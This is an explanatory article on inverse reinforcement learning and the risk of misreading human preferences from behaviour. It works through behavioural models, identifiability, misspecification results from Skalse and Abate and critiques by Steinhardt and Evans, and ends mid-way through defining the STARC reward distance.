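# The risks of inferring what people want from real behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning

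## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and what it assumes about people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. An IRL algorithm starts with a record of what a person, an animal or a machine did, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Economists do much the same when they infer "revealed preferences" from what people buy. Biologists have used IRL to study animals, and engineers use it to get reward functions for tasks that are hard to score by hand.

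The computer scientist Stuart Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates it as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time, measurements of what it could sense, and a model of the environment. People do not simply optimise, so anyone who applies IRL to them has to make an assumption about how their goals turn into actions, including mistakes. This assumption is the behavioural model, and most of the problems with using IRL to learn what people want come from it.

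### The problem in one commute

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled route choice on the roads around Pittsburgh using GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers. Each part of the formalism corresponds to something concrete in their set-up.

A state is the driver's situation, here the stretch of road under the car. The Pittsburgh network had more than 300,000 states. An action is a choice open to the driver in a given state, such as a left turn at the next junction. The transition dynamics are the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. Ziebart and colleagues treated these outcomes as certain, since a left turn reliably puts the car on the road to the left. However, a driver who picks a tunnel may find it clear or jammed. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step from state s, by action a, to state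 s′. For a commuter, most of these numbers are negative because driving takes time and fuel and causes stress, and they stop at the destination. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes how someone drives.

The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average over a whole trip. Ranking every possible policy by value gives the policy ordering. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the driver can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on.

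The IRL problem is then to recover R from π, or more realistically from a finite list of observed choices. Ramachandran and Amir gave it a Bayesian form. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before seeing any data, and updates it on the record of states and actions:

Pr(R | record) ∝ Pr(R) × Pr(a₁ | s₁, R) × Pr(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × Pr(aₖ | sₖ, R)

Each factor after the prior is the probability that a person with reward function R would have taken the recorded action, and this probability must come from the behavioural model. Multiplying the factors together also assumes that the demonstrator (the person whose behaviour is recorded) follows a policy that doesn't change over time. A driver who is still learning the city violates this assumption. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the demonstrator is always trying to earn reward and never explores,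 for example by taking a turn just to see where it goes.

The choice of prior matters. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat prior when the analyst has no idea what the rewards are, one concentrated near zero when most states probably matter little, and one with peaks at both extremes when a few goal states carry nearly all the reward. To act on the resulting posterior, the analyst can use the policy that is optimal for its average reward function, which they prove has the lowest expected loss.

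### Three models of how people choose

The oldest behavioural model is optimality. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took the observed behaviour to be the best possible under the unknown reward function:

π(a | s) > 0 only if a has the highest Q(s, a) of all actions in s

One wrong turn is enough to contradict this, unless the wrong turn was exactly as good as the right one. Ramachandran and Amir therefore used a softer rule, now usually known as the Boltzmann-rational model:

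π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′ in s

Better actions are exponentially more likely, but every action has some chance of being chosen. The parameter β measures how consistently the driver chooses better actions. When β is near zero, the driver chooses almost at random at each junction, and as β grows, the driver's behaviour approaches optimality.

The maximal causal entropy model starts from a different objective. Here the demonstrator maximises the expected value of

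Σ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ))]

where H is the entropy of the choice at each step. Entropy is zero if the driver always turns the same way and highest if every turn is equally likely, so α sets how much reward the demonstrator gives up to keep actions random. The model grew out of the Pittsburgh study, in which the probability of a whole route was proportional to the exponential of its total reward. That formula was exact only where actions have certain outcomes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, extended the approach to uncertain ones, and the causal version usually carries a reference to Ziebart's work of 2010.

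Skalse and Abate (2024) explain the defence of the model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. People with limited attention avoid plans that one mistake would ruin. For example, someone may take a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections they could miss. Although nobody thinks people calculate entropy, a reward for randomness roughly captures this preference for plans that tolerate mistakes.

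The policy that solves this objective looks almost like the Boltzmann formula:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Qsoft(s, a) / α)

Qsoft(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γ α ln Σ exp(Qsoft(s′, a′) / α)]

Where the ordinary Q looks only at the best continuation, Qsoft gives credit for having several good ones. Ziebart and colleagues show the effect with three equally good routes from A to B. Two of them share their first stretch of road and then fork; the third is separate from the start. Under the Boltzmann model the driver sees two equally good first moves, so the separate route gets 50% of the trips and the other two get 25% each. Under the entropy model all three get a third. (With α = 1 and no discounting, the fork adds ln 2 to the value of the shared road, which makes that first move exactly twice as likely.)

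In the same example, two analysts can fit a driver's record perfectly and still disagree about how good the routes are. If the driver uses each route a third of the time, an analyst with the entropy model concludes that the routes are equally good. An analyst with the Boltzmann model and β = 1 sees that the driver makes the first move toward the two forking routes twice as often as the alternative, and concludes that those routes are better by ln 2, about 0.7.

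### One inference by hand

The simplest case is a single choice with no later consequences. A driver picks road A over road B on 88% of mornings. Under the Boltzmann model the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(β × gap), where the gap is the reward of A minus the reward of B. Taking logarithms:

gap = ln(0.88 / 0.12) / β

With β = 1, the inferred reward gap between A and B is about 2. With β = 2, it is about 1, because a driver who chooses more consistently would produce the same split with a smaller gap. A ranks above B in both cases, but the size of the gap depends on the β assumed.

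Skalse and Abate prove that this holds well beyond a single choice. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the analyst only has the wrong β, the inferred reward function is the true one multiplied by a positive number, so it ranks policies in the same order. This error is harmless in a route planner for one driver. It matters when a road planner adds up two drivers' rewards to decide which road to widen, because the driver whose β is further off counts for too much or too little.

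Under the optimality model, drivers always choose the best option, so a driver who sometimes takes B must think B is as good as A, and the gap is zero. The same mornings therefore give a gap of 2, 1 or 0, depending on what the analyst assumed about drivers.

### Noise, ambiguity and the wrong model

IRL can go wrong because of random noise, partial identifiability or misspecification. These problems need different remedies, but people who discuss IRL often treat them as the same problem.

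Noise is the easy problem, because more data reduces it. If the 88% comes from 25 mornings, 22 on A and 3 on B, a rough 95% interval for the reward gap between A and B at β = 1 runs from 0.8 to 3.2. With 2,500 mornings at the same split, it shrinks to between 1.9 and 2.1. The driver's own inconsistency isn't a problem here either, because the Boltzmann model gives B some probability, and how often the driver chooses B is evidence of how large the gap is.

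Partial identifiability means that several reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour, even when the behavioural model is right. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data. The Bayesian formula shows why. If two reward functions give every recorded action the same probability, updating on the data multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative odds stay where the prior put them.

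How much this matters depends on which reward functions are in the same group. Three kinds of change to a reward function preserve its ordering of policies.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies the value of every policy by that number too, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Potential shaping assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Suppose γ = 0.9, and Φ is 10 on one bridge and 0 everywhere else. Driving onto the bridge then adds 9 to the reward. Driving off one step later subtracts 10, which is discounted to 9 at the moment of driving on, so the two cancel. In general, every intermediate term cancels in this way, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for all policies. A reward function that seems to describe a passion for bridges can therefore be equivalent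 to one that gives them no value.

Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose a tunnel is clear nine times in ten, and the reward is 0 for a clear run and −10 for a jam. The average is −1. If the rewards change to −2 for a clear run and +8 for a jam, the average is still −1 (0.9 × −2 plus 0.1 × 8). Every policy therefore keeps its value, even though the second reward function describes someone who prefers a jam to a clear run.

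Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions have the same policy ordering exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. They also show that the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models, with their parameters known, determine the reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution. Shaping, for example, shifts Q by the same amount for every action in a state, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged because they depend only on differences between actions. Scale does affect behaviour, since a driver with larger rewards at the same β chooses more consistently. So if either model is true of the demonstrator and the data are plentiful, IRL recovers the complete policy ordering. Concerns about IRL therefore have to be about whether those conditions hold.

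Optimal behaviour reveals much less about what a person wants. A driver who always takes the best route will make the same choice whether three routes are worth 10, 9 and 0 or 10, 0 and 9, so the choice doesn't show which of the other two is nearly as good. Skalse and Abate show that, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions, there are always reward functions that share the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently. Ng and Russell had already treated this "degeneracy" as a key issue and proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from its rivals. Some such rule is necessary because a reward function that is zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, but the rule is a convention, and the driver's behaviour provides no evidence for it.

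The positive result also holds only in the environment where the behaviour took place. Suppose roadworks raise the chance of a jam in the tunnel from one in ten to one in two. The first reward function now puts the tunnel at −5, and the jam-lover's version puts it at +3. The old behaviour could not distinguish the two, but they now imply opposite choices. Changing the discount rate causes the same problem for the bridge. At γ = 0.5 the later cost is worth only 5, so it no longer cancels the bonus of 9, and the bridge wrongly gains 4. Skalse and Abate prove that for all three standard models the worst case is as bad as their distance measure allows, even if the old and new dynamics differ in a single state. Their result concerns which rewards remain possible, but a good prior may well rule out a love of traffic jams. For the entropy model, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) found that demonstrations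 under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, can reduce the ambiguity.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the analyst's model of behaviour, f, and the process that produced the behaviour, g. A demonstrator with true reward function R follows the policy g(R). The analyst sees this policy and looks for a reward function R′ with f(R′) = g(R). If f and g differ, R′ can match the observed policy perfectly and still be wrong.

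A wrong assumption about β, which measures how reliably a person picks the better option, can change which choice seems to matter more to them, as well as the scale of the inferred rewards. Suppose that at a junction near home, the better turn is worth 2 more to a driver than the other. The driver is alert, with β = 1, and takes the better turn 88% of the time. At a junction near work, the better turn is worth 3 more, but the driver is distracted, with β = 0.25, and takes it only 68% of the time. An analyst who assumes β = 1 at both junctions infers gaps of 2 and 0.75, and wrongly concludes that the driver cares more about the junction near home. If a road closure allowed only one of the two better turns, a planner using these inferred rewards would keep the one near home, and a longer record of the driver's behaviour would only make the planner more confident in that mistake.

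The possible size of such errors can be worked out mathematically, and even slight mistakes about the discount rate or the transition dynamics turn out to be dangerous. Few dispute that the standard models are wrong about people. Skalse and Abate point to measurable differences between human data and data simulated from these models, and they expect every behavioural model to be misspecified to some degree, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

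### Copying a driver and understanding one

Whether it matters that an inferred reward function is wrong depends on what the function is for. One use is imitation, where the reward function is a means of learning a task from an expert. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took this approach to tasks such as driving, because it is hard to write down how a good driver trades off speed, safety and other goals. Their learner matches the expert's average feature counts, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, equal counts give an equal total reward, whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore drive as well as the expert even if it is quite wrong about why the expert turns left. Ziebart and colleagues rely on the same guarantee.

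Their results on the taxi data fit this. They tested each model on trips left out of its training data, measuring how much of the real route its most likely route covered. The entropy model scored 78.8%, a Boltzmann-type model 77.3%, and simply assuming that drivers take the fastest route 72.4%. Ziebart and colleagues report that their model's advantage in predicting routes is statistically significant. But the two IRL models scored within 1.5 percentage points of each other, even though they can yield different preferences from the same choices, as the three-route example showed. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that the inferred rewards are right. The entropy model also produced a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each stretch of road, which counts against routes made up of many short roads. Taxi drivers may dislike such routes, or the penalty may reflect something else about how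 they choose, and route matching cannot show which.

The other use is preference elicitation, which means finding out what someone wants, usually in order to act on it. Here the reward function is itself the intended result. Suppose a commuter avoids the motorway only because she has never noticed the new slip road. A system that imitates her repeats the detour and leaves her no worse off. A system that infers a dislike of motorways and plans on her behalf will permanently steer her away from the faster road, and may also steer her away from motorways in cities she has never driven in. Checking the inference against her past trips would not reveal the mistake, because a dislike of motorways predicts those trips very well.

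Imitation and preference elicitation overlap somewhat. Ramachandran and Amir recommend IRL for imitation partly because a reward function lets the learner compute a new policy when the environment changes. An imitator that does this relies on the reward function itself, with the ambiguity shown in the tunnel example. An imitator that stays on familiar roads can use a false reward function as long as it produces the right behaviour. Preference elicitation needs the reward function to be right, and it is the use people have in mind when they propose to learn human values from human behaviour.

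## The case that ordinary records of behaviour will mislead the method

Stuart Russell has proposed IRL as a way for future AI systems to learn human values. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, examined what could go wrong with that plan in a 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider IRL promising, and Evans has worked on versions of it that allow for human biases. They worry because records of behaviour contain only people's actions, not their values, and training rewards an IRL algorithm only for predicting those actions.

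### Good predictions from a wrong explanation

In a companion essay, *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt explains why a model can predict well and still be wrong about what lies behind its predictions. He calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true process. Fitting such a model to enough data recovers that setting, given some technical conditions. If no setting matches, the fit still produces an answer, but the answer depends on which data the analyst collected. For example, a straight line fitted to the curve y = x² has a slope of 1 between 0 and 1, and a slope of 9 between 4 and 5. More data from either interval would not change the slope fitted there.

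Steinhardt applies this to a shop that records what its customers buy but not the weather. Suppose a customer prefers cold drinks on warm days and hot drinks on cool days, and her preferred drink always has a reward 2 higher than the other. At β = 1, she buys the drink she prefers 88% of the time. If half the days are warm, half of her drinks are cold, and an analyst who ignores the weather infers a reward gap of zero. The analyst predicts her yearly purchases very well but wrongly concludes that she doesn't care what she drinks. Steinhardt notes that the analyst could also attribute her choices to something that merely coincides with warm weather, such as a summer discount.

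Steinhardt and Evans apply the same reasoning to cases where an observer is wrong about what actions a person could take, what information they had, or what their long-term plans were.

### What the person could have done

Suppose a lorry driver never uses a bridge because her lorry is too heavy for it. Under the standard models, an observer who thinks she could use it can explain her behaviour only by inferring that she dislikes the bridge. If the observer estimates that she crosses on one morning in a thousand, the inferred gap in reward between her usual route and the bridge is 6.9 at β = 1, and it keeps growing as more mornings pass without a crossing.

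It can also be hard to tell what someone did. A car that logs its own steering and braking can supply the states and actions that IRL needs. Steinhardt and Evans contrast this with a film of two pilots flying a plane, which skips forward in time and in which an action may be as slight as a nod. If someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow reflects his values. Labelling it as an action assumes that it does, and the IRL algorithm can't correct the label because it never observes the mental process behind the blow. This weakens one of IRL's main attractions, that any record of human behaviour, including videos and history books, could in principle serve as data.

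Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied mistakes about a person's options more systematically in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

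The choice set is the list of options a person chooses from. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of a choice depends on how it compares with everything else on the list, so a wrong list changes what one infers about the person's wants. Freedman and colleagues simulated this on four 20 × 20 grids, where a robot had to learn how a person felt about crossing lava and taking extra steps. The simulated person demonstrated the best path on her list. The robot inferred her reward function from that path twice, once assuming her real list and once assuming a wrong one, and planned a path each time. Regret is how much worse the second planned path was than the first, judged by her true reward function. It can be negative because, even with the correct list, the robot is guessing from one demonstration, and a wrong list may happen to bring the guess closer to the truth.

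| Where the best option was | Robot's list compared with the person's | Mean regret | Typical effect on the robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Left out some of her options | 0.04 | Too high |
| On both lists | Added options she lacked | −0.04 | Too low |
| On both lists | Did both | −0.001 | Too high |
| Only on the robot's list | Added options she lacked | 0.228 | Too low |
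| Only on the robot's list | Did both | 2.059 | No clear tendency |

As long as the person had the best option and the robot knew it, the robot's mistakes about the other options caused almost no loss on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if the person would give the same demonstration from the true list of options as from the list the robot assumes, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either list for the other. If assuming list X when the truth is Y loses 1, assuming Y when the truth is X gains 1, so the two cancel.

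The average regret in the last row is far worse, about equal to the reward of 2 for reaching the goal. But the median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list usually didn't change the robot's plan enough to matter. A few disastrous runs raised the average. The worst had a regret of 24.7, about half of the total across the 24 runs.

These disasters happen when the person's choice is the best she had but the worst of the options the robot assumes she had. Suppose she hates lava and must take a path that crosses either five or six squares of it. She takes the path with five. The robot is inferring whether a square of lava is worth −1 or +1 to her, with β = 1. Given her real options, her choice favours −1 by 2.7 to 1. If the robot wrongly assumes that her alternatives were paths crossing one and two squares, the same choice favours +1 by about 71 to 1.

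Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards a long list, because this makes the worst combination less likely. This advice wouldn't help with the peanuts, because the robot's list was already too long there, and since the shopper saw only one packet, the packet she bought was also the worst on that list. In another of their experiments, a single extra option led to a large regret of 0.666. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that she had also rejected a path that ended elsewhere and avoided the lava entirely. All of these people were simulated, and most of the lists were random, so we can't infer from the averages how often real observers make each kind of mistake.

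Economists have a more cautious way to handle unknown options. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) describes a model in which the analyst assumes only that each person chose the best option from a list of at least some minimum length. This allows for common ways of choosing, such as searching until something good enough turns up, which would be ruled out by assuming that people's lists have nothing to do with their preferences. Even so, in one version of the example, the set of preferences that the method returns shrinks to a single point as the misspecification gets worse, so a precise answer can result from a bad model.

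### What the person knew

Someone walks to a café and finds it closed. An analyst who assumes that people know everything relevant can't explain the trip by a wish for coffee, because none was available, and so infers that the person wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans point out that this mistake carries over to other situations, so a system that relied on this inference might suggest a walk past a café that is open.

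Their other examples show that one action can have many explanations. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Someone who keeps forgetting and resetting a password may appear to enjoy resetting passwords. Forgetting is particularly hard to model because people remember some strings of characters but not others. Conversely, a sensible plan may look irrational to an observer who knows less than the person who made it.

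An analyst can sometimes recover the reward function even when people have false beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people as comparing two short stretches of behaviour by adding the reward along each stretch to their own estimate of how good its end point is. In a simulation, the method recovered the same reward function from the choices of two people who had the same goal but different beliefs about their surroundings. But these people chose exactly as the model assumed, and they were answering questions asked for this purpose. An ordinary record of behaviour, such as where someone walked, doesn't include answers to such questions.

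### Alice's nine days

Steinhardt and Evans simulated one example, in which Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, for an immediate reward of −1, or wait, for an immediate reward of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day she delayed. After the deadline she can no longer get R. The analyst knows the immediate rewards and wants to infer R, which represents how much Alice cares about finishing.

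Alice waits until the last day to do the task. A perfectly rational Alice would do it on the first day or never, because she gains nothing by waiting. Steinhardt and Evans compared what two behavioural models imply as the days pass.

Their "Optimal" model assumes that Alice maximises her reward apart from some unknown amount of random noise. After six days of waiting, an analyst using this model is very confident that R is too small to justify the work, meaning that Alice doesn't care about the task. A scheduling program that trusted this estimate might drop the paper from her calendar three days before the deadline. When Alice does the work on day nine, the estimate of R jumps back to slightly above its value before the first day. The model can explain the whole sequence only by treating her choices as very noisy. If she had tossed a coin each day, her exact record would have had a probability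 of 1 in 512 whatever R was, so the record is almost no evidence about R.

The other model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is divided by 1 + kd. The reward's value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that, so people can change their minds as a date approaches. Suppose k = 1, R = 4, and the reward arrives two days after Alice does the work. Working today is worth −1 + 4/3, or about 0.33, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 4/4, or 0.5. Alice therefore prefers tomorrow, and when tomorrow comes she prefers the next day for the same reason. She works only on the last day, when the alternative is worth zero, even though she values finishing four times as much as she dislikes the work. Steinhardt and Evans' more flexible model could represent either this pattern or ordinary noisy rationality, and an analyst who used it never became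 confident that Alice didn't care.

The example makes a strong case against assuming rationality, but it makes the remedy look easier than it is, because the analyst knows that work costs exactly 1 every day. If the cost varies, a perfectly consistent Alice might wait for a day when the work is easy. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study a task with this kind of variation and prove that an analyst can infer almost nothing about a person's attitude to time from when they finish. If the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, then for any degree of present bias (extra weight on immediate costs and benefits), some distribution of daily costs and benefits explains the record exactly. This holds whether people fully understand their own bias or are completely unaware of it, and even if the analyst knows the exact probability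 of finishing on each day.

In one of their examples, two people each have a parking fine due within thirty days. One has no present bias, while the other counts every future payoff at 80% of an immediate one and faces a somewhat different spread of daily costs. Their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than half a percentage point, and both have about a 73% chance of paying on the last day if they haven't paid before. An analyst can also find a bias that isn't there. In a five-day example with an unbiased person, the analyst knew the average and variance of the daily payoffs but assumed the wrong shape for their distribution. Depending on the shape assumed, the best-fitting estimate was that the person counted future payoffs at 56% to 82% of their value.

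The same trade-off affects estimates of how much people dislike a task. In *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) simulated a chore with three deadlines and a penalty for missing each one, similar to a New York parking ticket. If the analyst assumes no present bias, the cost of doing the chore ranges up to about 1,490 on the worst days. If the analyst assumes that people give the future 80% of the weight they give the present, costs of up to about 1,090 fit almost the same behaviour. Heffetz and colleagues judge the remaining difference in behaviour too small to detect in practice. Forgetting can also cause delay. It can leave distinctive patterns, but the researchers suspect that real data would seldom reveal it.

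Hyperbolic discounting is therefore only one possible explanation of Alice's behaviour. *A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination*, a 2019 paper co-written by Wei Ji Ma, describes a model in which a rational agent sometimes chooses to procrastinate. The paper argues that discounting models struggle to explain which tasks people put off, why procrastinating often feels bad, and when people finally start. Asking people for more information can help. Heidhues and Strack show that an analyst who also knows what a person would pay to keep the option of waiting can sometimes estimate the bias closely. In their example, this took twenty periods of such data, and the analyst already had a value for the long-run discount rate from another source. With five periods, the data revealed nothing useful.

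Researchers have built IRL methods for several of these departures from rationality, including hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness and false beliefs. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), though, most methods still assume a behavioural model instead of learning one from data.

### Ninety-nine dull days

Alice's task took a single day, but longer plans raise a different problem, because the evidence about someone's goal may make up a tiny part of the record. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. An analyst who thinks this person enjoys boring work will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly, while one who understands the goal, and exactly how the work leads to it, will predict all 100. But if the second analyst wrongly expects the person to rest on two of the days, the score drops to 98. Anyone who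 chose between the two explanations by their accuracy would then choose the wrong one.

Steinhardt and Evans themselves raise the reasonable objection that real behaviour contains more detail than whether someone worked. A student who wants to pass an exam will concentrate on the topics that are likely to come up, while someone who reads textbooks for pleasure may not. An analyst who understands the goal can predict these details and should score better on a finer measure of success. One such measure is the log score, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the analyst gave to what happened.

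The log score does help, even without the extra details. Suppose the analyst who believes in a love of boring work gives boring work a 99% probability every day. Their total score over 100 days is 99 ln 0.99 + ln 0.01, or about −5.6, and most of the loss comes from day 100, when that prediction fails. The analyst who understands the goal scores better as long as they give what happens each day a probability of at least 94.6%, so they can be wrong about small things. But this margin shrinks as plans get longer. If the goal takes 1,000 days and the first analyst is 99.9% sure of boring work each day, the second needs a daily probability of about 99.2%.

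Steinhardt and Evans reply to the objection with a precedent from language modelling. At the time of their essay, the most successful models essentially treated text as a chain in which each word depends on the words before it. Linguists describe sentences as trees, with phrases nested inside other phrases, but models built on trees did worse or at least hadn't caught on. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that the tree structure matters mainly in uncommon sentences with long or nested dependencies, so modelling it correctly improves average accuracy only a little. Goals may be similar, since they make a visible difference on only a few days. The precedent shows that a model can be a better explanation and still predict less accurately. It doesn't show how often this would happen in IRL, and Steinhardt and Evans claim only that it is plausible.

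A reader of Steinhardt's companion essay objected more broadly that a capable learner wouldn't keep fitting a straight line to data that obviously form a curve, but would try other models until one seemed to fit. This works when the data show what is wrong, but the shop's records contain no temperatures, and the first 99 days of boring work look the same whether or not the person enjoys it.

Steinhardt suggests judging a model by how well it predicts behaviour in many different situations, including ones that haven't occurred. For example, if a shortcut to the goal appeared on day 50, someone who wanted the goal would take it, while someone who enjoyed the work would carry on. Steinhardt admits it is unclear how to train a model on situations nobody has observed. Steinhardt and Evans also doubt that predicting behaviour well across situations would be enough to identify values, since a smoker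 might keep smoking under any circumstances without valuing it. For long plans, they suggest identifying the few predictions that depend most on the person's goals and concentrating on getting those right.

### Short records of many people

An analyst needs to follow the same person for a long time to see them carry out a plan, but most available data consist of brief observations of many different people. Economists call the first kind of data panel data and the second repeated cross-sections, and they have long known that it is hard to work out what individuals did from repeated cross-sections. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with election polls that question different people each time. If support for Hillary Clinton rises by 2 percentage points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her from Donald Trump, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% switched away.

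The same ambiguity affects inferences about goals. If one person is studying on a Friday night and another is at a party, they may want different things, or they may be taking the same course and one has already taken the exam. Information about age or occupation can help distinguish these explanations, but Steinhardt and Evans are unsure whether it would be enough in general.

Companies such as Google and Facebook hold long records of individual people. These records suit IRL in one respect, because they can include both what was on the screen and what the person clicked. But they cover only life online. A student's log may show months of reading course notes and Wikipedia, with little trace of the exam, the pass mark or the internship that followed. The data then omit the rewards of a long plan more often than the work it took, so an analyst is likely to conclude that the student reads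 Wikipedia for its own sake. People who seldom use computers hardly appear in these records, and preferences about physical activities are hard to infer from clicks.

Better records would solve part of this. Rohin Shah, who included the essay in a 2018 series on value learning, notes that the worry about short-term data would disappear if the analyst had a person's entire policy (what they would do in every situation). The analyst would still need the right behavioural model to interpret it. The record of Alice's nine days was complete, but the analyst who assumed noisy rationality still learned almost nothing about how much she cared.

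## Proofs that a small modelling error can leave the reward far wrong

A defender of IRL could argue that its critics chose the examples of Alice and the lorry driver to make it look bad. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) looked for results that don't depend on examples. They worked out which errors in each of the three standard behavioural models still leave the inferred reward function correct. In 2024 they studied how wrong the reward function can get, and found that it can be further off than they had expected.

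### What counts as a guarantee

Let g again be the process that really produced the behaviour, and f the one the analyst assumes. If R* is the person's true reward function, the IRL algorithm returns some R_h that fits the observed policy:

f(R_h) = g(R*)

Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if every R_h that solves this equation is close enough to R*, whatever R* is. They also require that the rewards inferred with f be close enough to R* when f is correct, which rules out cases where g happens to avoid the policies from which f can't recover a close reward. The model f must be able to produce every policy that g can, because otherwise the equation may have no solution. Finally, f and g must differ, because otherwise there is no misspecification.

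The 2023 paper uses two standards for whether R_h is close enough to R*. The lenient standard requires them to have the same optimal policies, and the strict one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The strict standard matters when the best option becomes unavailable. For example, an analyst who knows only a driver's favourite road can't recommend another when that road is closed.

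### Which errors the standard models can absorb

The optimality model isn't robust to any modelling error. It fails the strict standard even when it is true of the person, because optimal behaviour doesn't reveal how the other options rank. It can meet the lenient standard only if the person uses all of the best actions and no others. Suppose two roads are equally good and a driver always takes the first out of habit. The analyst concludes that the second is worse, so the inferred reward has different optimal policies from the true one.

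The Boltzmann-rational model does much better. Skalse and Abate prove that it meets the lenient standard exactly when the person gives every action some chance and takes the best actions most often:

argmax π(a | s) = argmax Q(s, a) in every state s

An analyst with this model always takes the most frequent action to be the best one, so they identify the best action correctly whenever it is the most frequent, even if the other frequencies are far from what the model predicts. Suppose three roads are worth 10, 9 and 0 to a driver, who takes the best one on 50% of mornings, the second on 10% and, out of habit, the worst on 40%. With β = 1, the analyst infers that the worst road is worth only 0.2 less than the best, and the second 1.6 less. The analyst identifies the best road correctly but ranks the worst above the second. If roadworks close the best road, a planner using these rewards will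 send the driver down the worst.

To meet the strict standard, the person has to be Boltzmann-rational too, and the analyst can be wrong only about β. The true β may depend on the reward function, so a person with more at stake may be more careful everywhere, but it can't vary from one state to another. A driver who is alert near home and distracted near work breaks this rule. The driver still takes the better turn more often at a junction in either place, so the analyst finds the right optimal policy but misjudges at which junction a wrong turn is worse.

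The strict result for the maximal causal entropy model has the same form. The ordering is safe if the person maximises causal entropy and the analyst is wrong only about the weight α. Skalse and Abate found no comparably simple description of the errors this model tolerates under the lenient standard.

The entropy and Boltzmann models aren't interchangeable either, because an entropy-maximising person may prefer a worse action that leaves more good options open. In the earlier example of three routes, the fork in the shared road was worth an extra ln 2, or about 0.69. If the separate route were better than the other two by 0.5, an entropy-maximising driver would still take the shared road on 55% of trips. An analyst who assumed the Boltzmann model would conclude that the two routes along the shared road were better, and so would misidentify even the best route.

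The 2023 paper also shows that any error in the assumed discount rate or transition dynamics, however small, removes the guarantee under both standards. These standards are all-or-nothing, though, so a reward function fails even if it only swaps the order of two nearly equal policies. Skalse and Abate presumed that if the assumed discount rate and dynamics were nearly right, the inferred ordering would be nearly right too, but they left that question for later work.

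### Measuring how wrong a reward function is

To work out how far a modelling error can throw off the inferred reward, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, needed a way to measure the distance between two reward functions. Euclidean distance, which treats each reward function as a point and measures the straight line between them, can be small when two reward functions disagree and large when they agree. Suppose one reward function gives 0.01 for road A and 0 for road B. Its negative gives −0.01 and 0. The two are only 0.02 apart, yet they rank the roads in opposite ways. Multiplying every reward by a million moves the point a very long way but leaves the ranking unchanged. The choice of measure affects the conclusions, and Joey Hong and colleagues used Euclidean distance when they proved a more reassuring theorem.

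Skalse and Abate use a measure called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, which they had developed with others. It first removes every difference that has no effect on the ordering of policies:

1. Among all the reward functions that differ from R only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states, take the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer counts. Call the result s(R).
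3. The distance between R₁ and R₂ is half the Euclidean distance between s(R₁) and s(R₂).

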